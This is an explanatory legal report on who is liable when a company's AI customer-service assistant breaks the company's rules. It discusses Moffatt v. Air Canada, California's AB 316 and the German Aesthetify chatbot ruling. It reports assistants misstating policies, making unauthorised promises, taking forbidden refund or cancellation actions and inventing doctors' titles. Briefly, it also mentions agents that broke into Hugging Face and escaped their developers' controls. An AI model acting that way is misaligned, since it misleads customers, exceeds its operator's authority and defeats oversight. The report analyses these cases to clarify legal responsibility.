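# Who Is Liable When a Company's AI Assistant Breaks the Company's Own Rules

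## The parties, the rules an assistant can break, and the routes to liability

An AI customer-service assistant is a program that answers customers' questions in a business's name, usually in a chat window on the business's website. Most current ones run on a large language model, a program that learns patterns from a vast body of text and uses them to write new text. Some can also look up an order, cancel it, or pay out money. Because a language model composes each answer afresh instead of picking it from an approved list, an assistant sometimes gives an answer that conflicts with the business's own rules, and somebody loses money. Liability law decides who bears that loss. Courts have so far mostly applied old rules about misleading statements, contracts, carelessness and defective goods. For example, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's wrong account of the airline's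 bereavement fares.

### The parties

Suppose an online shop sells kitchen appliances and refunds goods returned within 30 days. It puts an assistant on its website to handle returns. The shop is the *operator*, the business that deploys an assistant under its own name. A smaller firm, the *vendor*, built the assistant, connected it to the shop's order records and drafted its written instructions. The vendor pays for access to a language model from a *model provider*, the company that trained it. One company can have two of these roles, since some shops build their own assistants and some model providers sell finished ones.

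The customer who types a question is at the other end of the chain. The assistant can also hurt people who never used it. Suppose a customer reports a crack in the base of her kettle, the assistant replies that the kettle is safe to use, and a week later boiling water scalds her guest. Unlike the customer, the guest had no say in using the assistant. Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that a liability regime has to take account of this difference in control, and contrasts a driver who decides to use a self-driving car with a hospital patient whose doctors use AI without the patient's knowledge.

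The model provider sells a model, and the vendor sells a system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as trained parameters plus an architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. The shop's customers interact only with a system. Sun and colleagues distinguish the two because regulators assign duties by role, and a blurred boundary between model and system leaves it unclear whose duty a fault breaches.

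Under the EU AI Act's definitions, listed on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the shop is a "deployer". A "provider" is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, so a shop that commissions an assistant and runs it under its own brand may well be both. The Act uses "operator" much more broadly than this report does, for everyone in the chain down to importers and distributors.

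### Three kinds of violation

The operator's policy is any rule the shop has set for its business or for the assistant. A violation is an answer or action by the assistant that conflicts with that policy.

The assistant can misstate a business rule. For example, a customer asks how long she has to return a kettle, and the assistant says 60 days. She returns it on day 45, the shop refuses the refund, and she is £80 worse off than if the assistant had told her the correct period.

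It can also promise something that nobody authorised. Another customer has owned his kettle for two years, and the assistant tells him that the shop will refund the full price. This answer commits the shop to doing something rather than describing its rule. In practice, descriptions and promises overlap. "You will get your money back if you return it within 60 days" is both, and a claimant's lawyer will plead whichever would recover more money.

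Finally, an assistant with access to the shop's systems can take a forbidden action, such as paying a refund that only staff may approve or cancelling a stranger's order. This can cause harm even if nobody believes anything the assistant says. Such violations become more likely as businesses move to AI agents, which *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes as systems that can independently take actions towards complex goals with only limited human oversight.

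Liability between the companies also depends heavily on where the shop kept the rule. In the 60-day example, the 30-day limit may have been in the assistant's instructions, or it may have existed only in a staff handbook or on a terms page that the vendor never saw. The customer cannot tell these cases apart and has no reason to care. If the assistant had the limit and still gave the wrong figure, that points towards the firms that built it, but if it never received the limit, that points towards whoever should have supplied it.

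The law on human representatives has a similar concept, called *actual authority*. An *agent* acts on behalf of another, the *principal*, and under the principal's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from an influential summary of US common law, ties an agent's actual authority to what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, given what the principal has conveyed to the agent. A new clerk who has never seen the handbook might reasonably think a day-45 refund was fine, but not if his manager had told him "30 days". Courts are unlikely to spend much time on what a chatbot reasonably believes, but they can look at what the shop and the vendor gave it to work with.

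### What every claimant has to establish

The assistant cannot be sued because it is not a legal person, and it has no money to pay damages. The claimant therefore has to connect the harm to a company.

Some routes make that connection through fault. *Negligence* makes a party liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, while *strict liability* makes a party liable for the harm it caused however careful it was. To win in negligence, the scalded guest must show that someone in the chain made a careless decision, such as a vendor that never tested the assistant on safety questions. Under strict liability, she can focus on what went wrong with the assistant itself, without examining the vendor's conduct.

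The kind of loss matters as much as the standard. *Pure economic loss* is lost money without injury to a person or damage to property. The customer's missing £80 is pure economic loss, but if the scald keeps the guest off work for a week, her lost wages are not, because they follow from a bodily injury. Courts in many countries readily compensate the wages but are reluctant to compensate the £80 unless the claimant has a contract or relied on a statement made to her, because they fear endless claims. Most violations by a refund assistant cause only pure economic loss, which rules out a good part of the law regardless of the other facts.

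### The legal routes

**Misrepresentation** is the natural route for the customer who heard "60 days". *Negligent misrepresentation* is a careless false statement on which someone reasonably relies to their loss. That person sues the business that made the statement or on whose behalf it was made. Whether a chatbot's answer counts as the shop's statement was an open question in English law until July 2026, when the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* offered an answer. The Taskforce is an industry-led group that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology. These do not bind judges, but courts have cited earlier ones. According to *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, the Taskforce thinks a court would probably treat a website chatbot's statements as the business's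 own, since a business may represent that it has authorised the information on its site. Someone who merely passes on text as AI output, with no knowledge or belief about it, probably isn't responsible for its accuracy.

Slaughter and May report that the Taskforce would have courts look at the careless acts that permitted the output, such as decisions in design, testing and deployment. Leaving the refund limit out of the assistant's instructions is one such act. The claim becomes one of deceit if the business knew the answer was false, or was reckless about whether it was true, and intended customers to act on it.

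Damages for misrepresentation usually aim to put the claimant where she would have been without the false statement. The day-45 customer recovers her £80, because with the right answer she would have returned the kettle in time. The man with the two-year-old kettle recovers his postage at most, because he would not have got a refund even with the right answer.

**Contract and apparent authority.** He therefore needs a contract, because contract damages aim to give the claimant what the other side promised. But nobody at the shop agreed to anything. McDermott Will & Emery, in *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024), point out that a chatbot lacks the legal capacity to make a contract and, strictly, cannot be an agent either, because it is not a natural or legal person. It can be a tool the business uses to deal with customers, much like an order form. On that view the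 shop itself made the refund offer, and the dispute depends on whether a reasonable customer would have taken the offer as genuine.

The alternative is *apparent authority*, the rule that a business is bound by a representative who reasonably appears to be authorised. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024), a set of teaching materials, explains that actual and apparent authority both require a reasonable belief that traces back to the principal's conduct, but in apparent authority the belief is the outsider's rather than the agent's. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from the US federal appeals court for the western states, requires the claimant to prove that the supposed principal caused the belief that the agent was its agent, that the claimant relied on this to his detriment, and that the reliance was reasonably justified. Under the instruction, the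 agent's own acts alone can never create the relationship. A claim would therefore rest on the shop having put the assistant on its site, under its logo, as customer service, and not on the assistant's assurance that it "can approve this".

In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa argues that the doctrine can extend to software without treating AI as a legal person, because the business chose and configured the chatbot, while the customer cannot check whether a promise is authorised when relying on it. The obvious objection is McDermott Will & Emery's point about personhood. The Taskforce does not settle the matter for England, since it left contract formation out of its statement. On either theory, ordinarily only the customer can sue, and only the shop can be sued, because they are the parties to the supposed contract. An absurd promise also fails on either theory, because a customer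 who gets a refund assistant to promise him a free kitchen, for example, will struggle to show that he reasonably believed it.

Contract law also covers some forbidden actions. If the assistant cancels a customer's paid order and the shop never delivers, the shop has broken the contract of sale. In common-law countries, it is generally no defence that the shop took care.

**Unfair-competition and consumer law.** Claimants under these laws may never have spoken to the assistant. Many countries prohibit businesses from misleading consumers and let a regulator enforce the ban. Some, including Germany, also let competitors and consumer associations sue. They typically seek an order that the company stop giving the false answer, with a penalty if it happens again, and they don't need to prove that any customer lost money. Compensation for individual customers is less consistently available. *Who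 Pays When AI Causes Harm?*, from the legislation-tracking firm MultiState, describes bills in several US states that would make companies liable for financial losses caused by materially misleading information from their customer-service bots.

**Negligence.** This is the general route for claims that don't rest on a contract or a false statement, and the one most open to outsiders. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused foreseeable harm. The guest could sue the shop, the vendor or the model provider, with sharply different chances of success. Whittaker, a member of the Taskforce's expert group, summarises its view in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* A careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application, but the developer of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances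 unlikely to be liable for uses it could not foresee. A vendor that builds refund assistants develops a narrowly targeted application, so on this view it is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm.

The guest cannot rely on *vicarious liability*, which makes an employer liable for an employee's wrong even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. Whittaker reports the Taskforce's conclusion that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because it is not a legal person that could commit a wrong. An employer is still liable for an employee who misuses AI.

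Negligence is a poor route for recovering purely financial losses. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, wants US courts to widen it so that people could recover for economic injury when a model's behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. An honest mix-up between 30 and 60 days would hardly qualify.

**Product liability.** Makers and sellers of a defective product are liable for the harm it causes, in many legal systems even without fault. The guest's obvious defendant is the kettle's manufacturer. Whether she can also treat the assistant as a defective product depends on where she lives. In England, Whittaker notes, strict liability currently reaches AI only inside physical products, and pure software is unlikely to count as "goods". The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly covers software placed on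 the market after 8 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, so the shop cannot. Individuals can claim from the manufacturer, from the manufacturer of a defective component and, in some cases, from others in the supply chain. The Directive covers death and injury, damage to property not used purely for professional purposes, and the destruction of non-professional data. If the assistant wiped a customer's account, the cost of restoring the recipes she had saved there could qualify. Her £80 could not, because pure economic loss does not by itself create liability under the Directive.

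### Who pays first, and who pays in the end

Each of these routes determines who compensates the injured person. The companies then dispute *recourse*, which is whether the one that paid can recover from the others. The claimant takes no part in this dispute, and different law applies. Whittaker reports the Taskforce's view that contract will generally be the main basis for sharing liability along an AI supply chain, and that the parties are free to set performance standards and limit liability. They usually use an *indemnity*, a promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims, and a *liability cap*, a ceiling on what one party can recover from the other.

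Suppose 500 customers relied on the 60-day answer and lost £80 each. The shop owes them £40,000. The assistant's instructions contained the 30-day limit, and the vendor accepts that its software mishandled them, but its contract caps its liability at one year's fees, £12,000. The shop recovers that much and bears the remaining £28,000. The vendor recovers nothing from the model provider, whose terms exclude any responsibility for the accuracy of answers. If the shop had never given the vendor its refund rule, the customers would still receive their £40,000, but the shop would bear all of it.

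The order can also reverse. If the guest sues the vendor and wins, the vendor pays her. But if the shop had agreed to indemnify the vendor against claims arising from the assistant's use, the shop must then reimburse the vendor, even though the shop was never a defendant.

Caps and indemnities agreed between the companies don't reduce what the guest can claim, because she didn't sign those contracts. Under the EU Directive, an injured person can pursue any company liable for the damage for the whole of it, and no contract term can limit what the companies owe that person. They have more freedom to limit what they owe one another, and a very small software firm can even have its business customer waive recourse in advance. The guest is still paid as long as at least one of the liable companies is solvent.

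Sometimes the operator itself bears the loss and nobody outside the chain is harmed. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) describes a retailer that loses millions in sales because its AI system badly underestimates Christmas demand for a best-selling product, and raises the question of whether the retailer, the application supplier or the model developer should bear the loss. The appliance shop is in the same position if its assistant pays out refunds that its instructions forbid. The shop cannot use the EU Directive and its loss is purely economic, so in practice it will recover whatever its contract with the vendor allows.

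## Moffatt v. Air Canada: the airline pays for its chatbot's mistake

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot how to get a bereavement fare. Air Canada offers these reduced fares to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family.

The main evidence in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a screenshot of the airline chatbot's answer. The chatbot told Moffatt that customers who had to travel immediately, or had "already travelled", could claim the reduced bereavement rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to another page of the airline's site, which correctly stated that the policy did not cover requests made after the trip.

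Moffatt bought the outward ticket that day for CA$794.98 and the return ticket five days later for CA$845.38. Moffatt also phoned the airline on the 11th, and an employee put the bereavement fare at about CA$380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned whether customers could apply after flying. Moffatt first applied on 17 November. In February 2023, after months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused to pay, so Moffatt claimed CA$880 before the tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia.

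### The five elements

Moffatt had no lawyer and named no legal ground. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation and took the five-element test from *Queen v. Cognos*, a 1993 judgment of the Supreme Court of Canada.

The defendant must owe the claimant a duty of care. Rivers found that the ordinary commercial relationship between a service provider and a consumer created one. The statement must also be untrue, inaccurate or misleading. This was hardly in dispute, because the airline's own page contradicted the chatbot.

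Next, the defendant must have made the statement negligently. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. The airline argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule on the other page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

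The claimant must have reasonably relied on the statement. Rivers held that Moffatt had, because a customer cannot know that one part of the site is accurate and another is not. Thompson, writing for the law firm Dentons in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, concludes that a link to the real policy does not make up for a wrong summary of it.

Finally, the reliance must have caused a loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare. Moffatt had asked about the fares beforehand and then pursued the refund for months, which was consistent with that account.

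### The damages

Rivers applied the usual rule for misrepresentation and measured the loss as the price paid minus the tickets' market value. Rivers used the CA$380 from the phone call as the market value. Air Canada had made only a general denial and filed no evidence of a different fare, so Rivers inferred that it had no helpful evidence. Moffatt would also have owed taxes and airport charges on the cheaper tickets, so Rivers added those back.

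| | Paid (CA$) | Cost with the bereavement fare (CA$) |
|---|---|---|
| Vancouver to Toronto | 794.98 | 474.23 |
| Toronto to Vancouver | 845.38 | 505.25 |
| Total, as the tribunal gave it | 1,630.36 | 979.48 |

Rivers awarded Moffatt the difference, CA$650.88. Interest of CA$36.14 and tribunal fees of CA$125 brought the order to CA$812.02. Air Canada wanted credit for a CA$200 goodwill coupon, but Moffatt had not accepted it.

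The tribunal made two arithmetic errors. The two ticket prices add up to CA$1,640.36, and the components of the cheaper outward ticket (380 plus 62.12 plus 22.11) add up to CA$464.23. Each error cost Moffatt CA$10, so by the tribunal's method the award should have been CA$670.88.

The method worked for Moffatt because Air Canada offered bereavement fares to people who applied in time. If the chatbot had invented the discount, there would have been no CA$380 fare to treat as the market value, and Moffatt would probably have needed a contract claim to recover the difference, like the man with the two-year-old kettle.

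### "A separate legal entity"

The case is famous for Air Canada's defence that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the airline may never have put it in those words. The Civil Resolution Tribunal recorded the airline as arguing, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers interpreted this as follows: "In effect, Air Canada suggests the chatbot is a separate legal entity". Later accounts dropped the "in effect". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reproduces a BBC article that quotes the phrase as the airline's own. The argument on record is broader and stranger, because it would also have excused the airline for what its human staff told customers.

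Rivers called it "a remarkable submission" and rejected it in a few sentences. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. The answer was therefore the airline's own statement, so Rivers did not need to apply agency law or decide what a chatbot is.

Older cases on automation support the same conclusion. On his blog, Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman quotes a British Columbia judge's remark that "Liability is not avoided by automating the actions in question", and cites a 1972 US appeal decision that held an insurer to a policy renewal its computer had produced. A German court has rejected a similar defence from a clinic. Making software a legal person would take legislation. Delaware officials proposed a step in that direction in July 2026. Claims Journal (2026) describes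 the proposed legal form as giving corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously, a category that does not include an airline's chatbot.

Air Canada's other defence might have been stronger. It relied on terms in its domestic tariff, the set of terms on which it carries passengers, but only described them and never filed a copy. Rivers held that a "sophisticated litigant" should know better, and that the airline had not proved a contractual defence. The case therefore leaves open whether a suitable term could have defeated the claim. Air Canada does not seem to have relied on its website terms either, although Sookman points out that companies commonly use such terms to disclaim liability for AI errors. In *A Word of Caution*, the law firm McMillan recommends warnings but says they may not fully protect a company. The same issue has since come up over Google's AI answers.

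### How much weight the decision can bear

The tribunal's decisions do not bind any court. Rivers decided this case on the documents, without an oral hearing. The claimant had no lawyer, and an employee spoke for the airline. Five days after the ruling, Hedley (2024) sent fellow private-law scholars a message titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calling the ruling "a low-level decision" on a problem "only rather superficially analyzed", but probably the first of many like it.

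Reasonable care is the least developed part of the analysis. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada was careless. Rivers's two reasons, about the trustworthiness of the other page and the burden of double-checking, explain why a customer could believe the chatbot, but they don't address how the airline built, tested or updated it. In effect, Rivers inferred carelessness from the wrong answer, which comes close to strict liability. Sookman regrets the lack of explanation and suggests that Air Canada might have described how it trained and tested the chatbot, and argued that the answer was inaccurate but not negligent. But only Air Canada had that evidence, and it offered none. Rivers had already drawn an inference against the airline for its silence about the fare, and could have done the same here. The result looks right on this record, but it gives little guidance for cases where the operator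 presents good test results.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and Rivers made no finding that it used AI. In *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, from the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine, an airline spokesperson later said the chatbot was developed before generative AI became available. Moffatt's conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. McMillan suggests that the chatbot may have matched keywords to scripted replies, in which case the error could have come from a bad or outdated script.

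That would make carelessness much easier to infer, since somebody at the airline or its supplier wrote the wrong sentence or failed to correct it. A language model, by contrast, can misstate a rule that its instructions contain correctly, even after passing every test the operator ran. The dispute would then be about how much testing is reasonable. After learning of the spokesperson's comment, Sookman added that the case offers no insight into misrepresentation by AI chatbots. This goes a little far, because Rivers's reason for treating the answer as the airline's own did not depend on how the software composed it.

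Lawyers told National Magazine that a generative chatbot would raise two further problems. Sookman asked whether a customer who knows that AI systems make mistakes can reasonably rely on their advice. A customer in 2026 is more likely to know this than Moffatt was in 2022. Meghan Bridges, a litigator, asked whether the AI's developer would owe a duty of care to a customer with whom it has no contract, which Canadian courts had not yet decided. Kirsten Thompson of Dentons compared the operator to an employer who blames a staffing agency for sending a bad temp, while the agency blames the employer's training. On the Dentons blog, she advises the two companies to settle in their contract which of them is responsible.

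### California bars the defence

California's legislature addressed the argument that the AI acted alone without waiting for a higher court to rule on it. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, adds a section to the state's Civil Code. Under it, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI did the harm "autonomously". The governor signed the bill on 13 October 2025, and the law firm Baker Botts gives its effective date as 1 January 2026.

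The three verbs cover the model provider, the vendor and the operator. When Assembly member Maggy Krell introduced the bill in January 2025, the California Legislature's text covered only defendants who "developed or used" AI, so a vendor might have argued that adjusting somebody else's model was neither. The section also applies to public bodies, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) warns of possible liability costs for state and local agencies that use AI.

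The statute defines AI as a machine-based system that varies in autonomy and can infer from its input how to generate outputs. A language model clearly qualifies. A program that matches keywords to scripted replies arguably infers nothing, so Air Canada's chatbot might have fallen outside the statute, even though the legislature cited it as an example of the defence in use.

The bill's supporters were more concerned with harm to children than with refunds. Its sponsors were the Children's Advocacy Institute and the Organization for Social Media Safety, and the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) cites cases in which AI coaxed children into self-harm. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) describes the bill as "largely preemptive", because no court had tested the autonomy defence.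 Defendants in AI cases had instead invoked free speech or Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for other people's content, or had argued that the claimant failed to prove negligence or a defect.

AB 316 still allows those arguments. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that the bill might exclude all evidence about the AI system. An amendment of 2 September 2025 addressed their objection. A defendant can still present any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence of *comparative fault*, the share of blame that belongs to someone else.

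If the appliance shop is in California and a customer sues it for negligence over the 60-day answer, the shop cannot argue that the model made up the figure on its own. It can argue that she had read the correct period in her order confirmation and so did not rely on the assistant. It can also use its test results to show that it could not have foreseen the error, and blame the vendor for mishandling the rule.

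Foreseeability will be the hard part of applying AB 316. The California Assembly's analysis gives the example of a company that skips safety tests on its navigation software for self-driving cars. At an unmarked road closure, a car speeds up instead of stopping and hits a pedestrian. Under AB 316 she wins if she shows flaws in the design or testing, whatever the software "decided". But the analysis also describes the bill as an attempt to bar the argument that an AI acted unforeseeably, while the enacted text expressly preserves evidence on foreseeability. The text should prevail. A company can then argue about what careful people would have predicted, but cannot argue that the software's independence is a separate cause that relieves everyone of liability, though the two arguments will sound much alike at trial.

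TechNet also complained that the bill would create strict liability. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis gives the better reading, that claimants must still prove every element of their case. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, acknowledged that it would not make any case easier to prove. If the shop tested its assistant properly, the customer can still lose a negligence claim and not get her refund.

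### The Federal Trade Commission's chairman

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the US ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, rejected much the same excuse at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) quotes him as refusing to accept that agents "break loose" or have "wills and desires of their own". Ferguson said audit trails would show that people had told the agents what to do, and that those people should bear the consequences, as a man who wields a hammer does.

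The hammer analogy fits a company whose agent did as it was told. It fits a refund assistant less well, because the log may show that the operator wrote 30 days and the assistant answered 60. That log would help the operator against a charge of carelessness, but much less against the FTC, because a business practice can be deceptive under US law without any intent to deceive.

Ferguson's record suggests that the FTC would pursue a shop that uses an AI refund assistant before the company that trained the model. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* recounts that Ferguson dissented in 2024 when the commission penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. Ferguson objected to punishing a developer because other people might use its tool to deceive, and the FTC later withdrew the order under Ferguson's chairmanship. The FTC has since reportedly opened an investigation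 into OpenAI and Anthropic, but it concerns agents that escaped the developers' own controls.

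## The Aesthetify judgment in Germany: a clinic answers for its chatbot

Jake Moffatt had to prove a loss to recover anything from Air Canada, but a consumer association in Germany won a case over a chatbot's false answers without showing that they had cost anybody money. The defendant, Aesthetify GmbH of Recklinghausen, advertises laser, Botox and hyaluronic acid treatments, according to the German law firm Härting. Its two managing directors are doctors and media personalities who call themselves "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". A chatbot on the company's website answered visitors' questions and offered them appointments.

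The dispute was about the word *Facharzt*, the German title for a medical specialist who has completed officially recognised further training in a field and passed an examination. Neither director had done so.

In its judgment of 12 May 2026 (case 4 UKl 3/25), the Higher Regional Court of Hamm (Oberlandesgericht Hamm) described three exchanges with the chatbot from 3 April 2025. When asked whether Rick and Nick were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot said yes. When asked which specialist title they held, it said both were specialists in aesthetic medicine. When asked simply whether they were specialists, it called them specialists in aesthetic treatments. It ended each answer by offering an appointment. Of the three titles, only the surgical one exists, though its exact name varies between Germany's regional medical chambers.

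The website had never called the directors specialists, but it had advertised that some of the clinic's current and former doctors held specialist titles in plastic surgery and dermatology. The court did not investigate how the error arose. The chatbot may have attributed these employees' titles to their better-known bosses, but that would not explain the two titles it made up.

### A repair, but no signature

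On 10 April 2025 the Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen, the state's consumer association, sent the clinic a warning letter. The association asked for €260 towards its costs and for a signed undertaking not to repeat the claims, with a penalty for any breach.

The clinic switched the chatbot off at once and had it reworked. The chatbot now had an instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the word "Facharzt", and a keyword filter suppressed the word if it still appeared in the finished answer. In a letter of 23 April the clinic admitted that the answers had been wrong and called them a "regrettable technical oversight". But it neither signed nor paid, and after a second deadline passed, the association sued.

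Even after the chatbot was fixed, a court could order the clinic not to give the false answers, because German law presumes that a business that has broken the unfair-competition rules once may do so again. Normally, only an undertaking not to repeat the violation, backed by a penalty, removes that presumption.

### What the clinic argued

The clinic mainly argued that the answers were not its own acts. It said the chatbot calculated them autonomously from statistical probabilities, within set limits, and nobody at the clinic controlled individual answers or had decided to call the directors specialists. It also said it was impossible to tell whether the error came from the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some combination of these.

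The clinic also said that it had not been careless. An outside vendor, Curia Consulting GmbH, had developed, configured and trained the chatbot using only the clinic's own web pages and FAQs. These texts were stored in a vector database, from which software retrieves the passages closest in meaning to a question, and they contained nothing false about the directors' qualifications. The clinic argued that a sensible business in its position would have had no reason to take precautions before anybody complained.

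Finally, the clinic argued that the false answers could not have influenced anyone's decisions, because people know that AI makes mistakes and would in any case look at each doctor's profile on the website, which was accurate.

The association said it did not know how the chatbot worked or who had built it. The court did not have to settle either point, because the clinic lost even on its own version of the facts.

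### The answers as the clinic's own conduct

Germany's Unfair Competition Act prohibits misleading commercial acts that are likely to lead consumers into decisions they would not otherwise have made. The Act lists false information about a trader's qualifications as an example. It defines a "commercial act" as conduct by a person that is directly connected with promoting sales, so the clinic would not be liable under the Act if the chatbot's answers were not the clinic's conduct.

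The Hamm court relied on a 2021 decision of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, about software that generated contracts from a customer's entries. The Federal Court had attributed the finished contract to the company behind the software, although no employee had worked on it. The Hamm court saw no important legal difference between the two cases. In both, a business had decided to offer the software to the public in that form, even though nobody decided on the individual output.

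The judges acknowledged that the contract generator assembled passages that people had written beforehand, while the chatbot perhaps did not. They thought this made no difference, because both programs handled each query without human help and the chatbot also drew on material it had been given. This is the weakest step in the argument, because a program that combines approved paragraphs cannot invent a medical title, and the clinic's chatbot invented two. The difference matters a great deal to whether the clinic could have foreseen the answer. It matters less to whose answer it was, because people encounter both kinds of program as the company's own service, and the company runs both to win customers.

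The clinic wanted the court to apply the more lenient rule for companies whose services outsiders use to break unfair-competition law, as sellers on an online marketplace can. Under that rule, the company is liable only if it failed to take possible and reasonable precautions. The court held that the rule applies to breaches by third parties and that a chatbot is not a third party, so the clinic had committed the breach itself. The clinic also cited the Federal Court of Justice's 2013 ruling on Google-style autocomplete, which held a search engine liable for harmful suggestions only if it had breached a duty to check. The Hamm court answered that this form of liability no longer applies in unfair-competition law.

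Because the chatbot's answers counted as the clinic's own conduct, its care in preparing the chatbot did not matter. According to *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a case summary by the law firm CMS, the clinic would have been responsible even if the chatbot had been programmed only with correct data.

The clinic could not avoid liability by blaming its vendor, Curia, either. Section 8(2) of the Act makes a business answer for breaches by the people it commissions, so the court treated Curia's decisions as the clinic's. It did not matter which company had made the mistake. However, the provision covers only claims to stop or undo a breach, so a patient seeking damages could not use it to hold the clinic responsible for Curia's carelessness. Whether the clinic can recover its costs from Curia depends on their contract. The developer of the underlying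 model was not a party to the case.

### How the repair became evidence

The court described the chatbot as a technical means of communicating with customers, over which the clinic had sufficient control. The clinic had said that the system worked autonomously, and the judges were willing to assume that the clinic did not steer individual answers. But after the warning letter, the clinic easily got the chatbot changed so that the false answers stopped. The court took this as proof that the clinic could give the chatbot specific instructions.

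Although the Hamm court used the clinic's repair as evidence against it, leaving the chatbot alone would have been worse for the clinic, because each further false answer would have been another breach. The association could also have proved control in other ways, for instance from the instructions the chatbot already had. In the United States, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars claimants from using a later repair to prove negligence, partly to avoid discouraging repairs. However, it allows them to use the repair to prove control, or that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes the point. The Hamm court used the clinic's repair for those two purposes, so the American rule might not have kept it out.

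Härting reads the judgment as requiring that the operator be responsible for the tool and have sufficient influence over it. This would be harder to apply to a small business that rents a finished assistant and cannot change its instructions or add filters. The business could argue that it controlled whether to have the assistant but not what it answered. The court said generally that a chatbot's statements are its operator's acts because the operator has sufficient influence on the system and sets it in motion. A business that can remove the assistant from its site would probably meet that test, but the court did not have to decide this because Aesthetify had far more control.

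### Would care have saved the clinic?

For the sake of argument, the judges then accepted the clinic's view of the law, under which its liability depended on reasonable care. They concluded that it would have lost anyway. Under the rule for third-party breaches, German courts weigh the risk and the importance of the threatened interest against the cost of preventing the harm and the defendant's commercial interest in the activity.

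The court thought the question about specialist titles was an obvious one. People considering a cosmetic procedure have a strong interest in the doctor's training, partly because the media have reported on botched procedures for years. The clinic knew this, since it advertised the titles of the employees who had them. In its written defence of July 2025 it denied advertising them, but it conceded the point eight days before the hearing. Courts also hold health businesses to especially strict standards. The clinic, or its vendor, should therefore have realised that the chatbot might *hallucinate* (make up) a qualification for two directors whom patients knew from the media. The later repair was easy, so the clinic could reasonably have been expected to do the same work before launching the chatbot.

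This examination of care was largely missing from *Moffatt*, where the tribunal inferred carelessness from the wrong answer, but it relies on hindsight. The clinic knew exactly which word to block only after the complaint. Before the launch, it would have had to guess, and it would have needed safeguards for every other question a careful clinic might predict, about prices, risks or healing times. Together these would cost more than the one filter. Härting similarly argues that operators can hardly foresee every answer when they set up an assistant, and are likely to learn of a breach only from the faulty answer itself.

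Still, the argument is convincing on these facts. The clinic was selling the services of two famous doctors, and one of the first things a cautious patient would ask is whether they are specialists. The chatbot got the answer wrong three times in a row, so a short trial with a list of likely questions would have had a good chance of exposing the error. The argument would be much less convincing for an odd question that no tester would think of, but under the court's main reasoning the clinic would be liable for a wrong answer to that question too.

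The court left open whether another rule applies when a user provokes a false answer with a slanted question. It found the three questions in this case neither slanted nor suggestive. That seems fair for the last two, but the first contained the false title and could be answered with a plain yes. The court raised the issue at the end of its discussion of care, so it is unclear whether provocation could also defeat the main argument that an answer is the operator's conduct because the operator runs the system. This will matter if competitors start testing one another's assistants, since a patient tester can often get a language model to make a false statement.

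### "Everybody knows that AI makes mistakes"

The court rejected the argument that customers give little weight to what a chatbot tells them. The clinic had not shown that this was generally true, and the judges said there was no such general pattern. In their view, many consumers place particular trust in a computer's answer because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people. The court added that the clinic would hardly have put a chatbot on its website if potential customers distrusted its answers.

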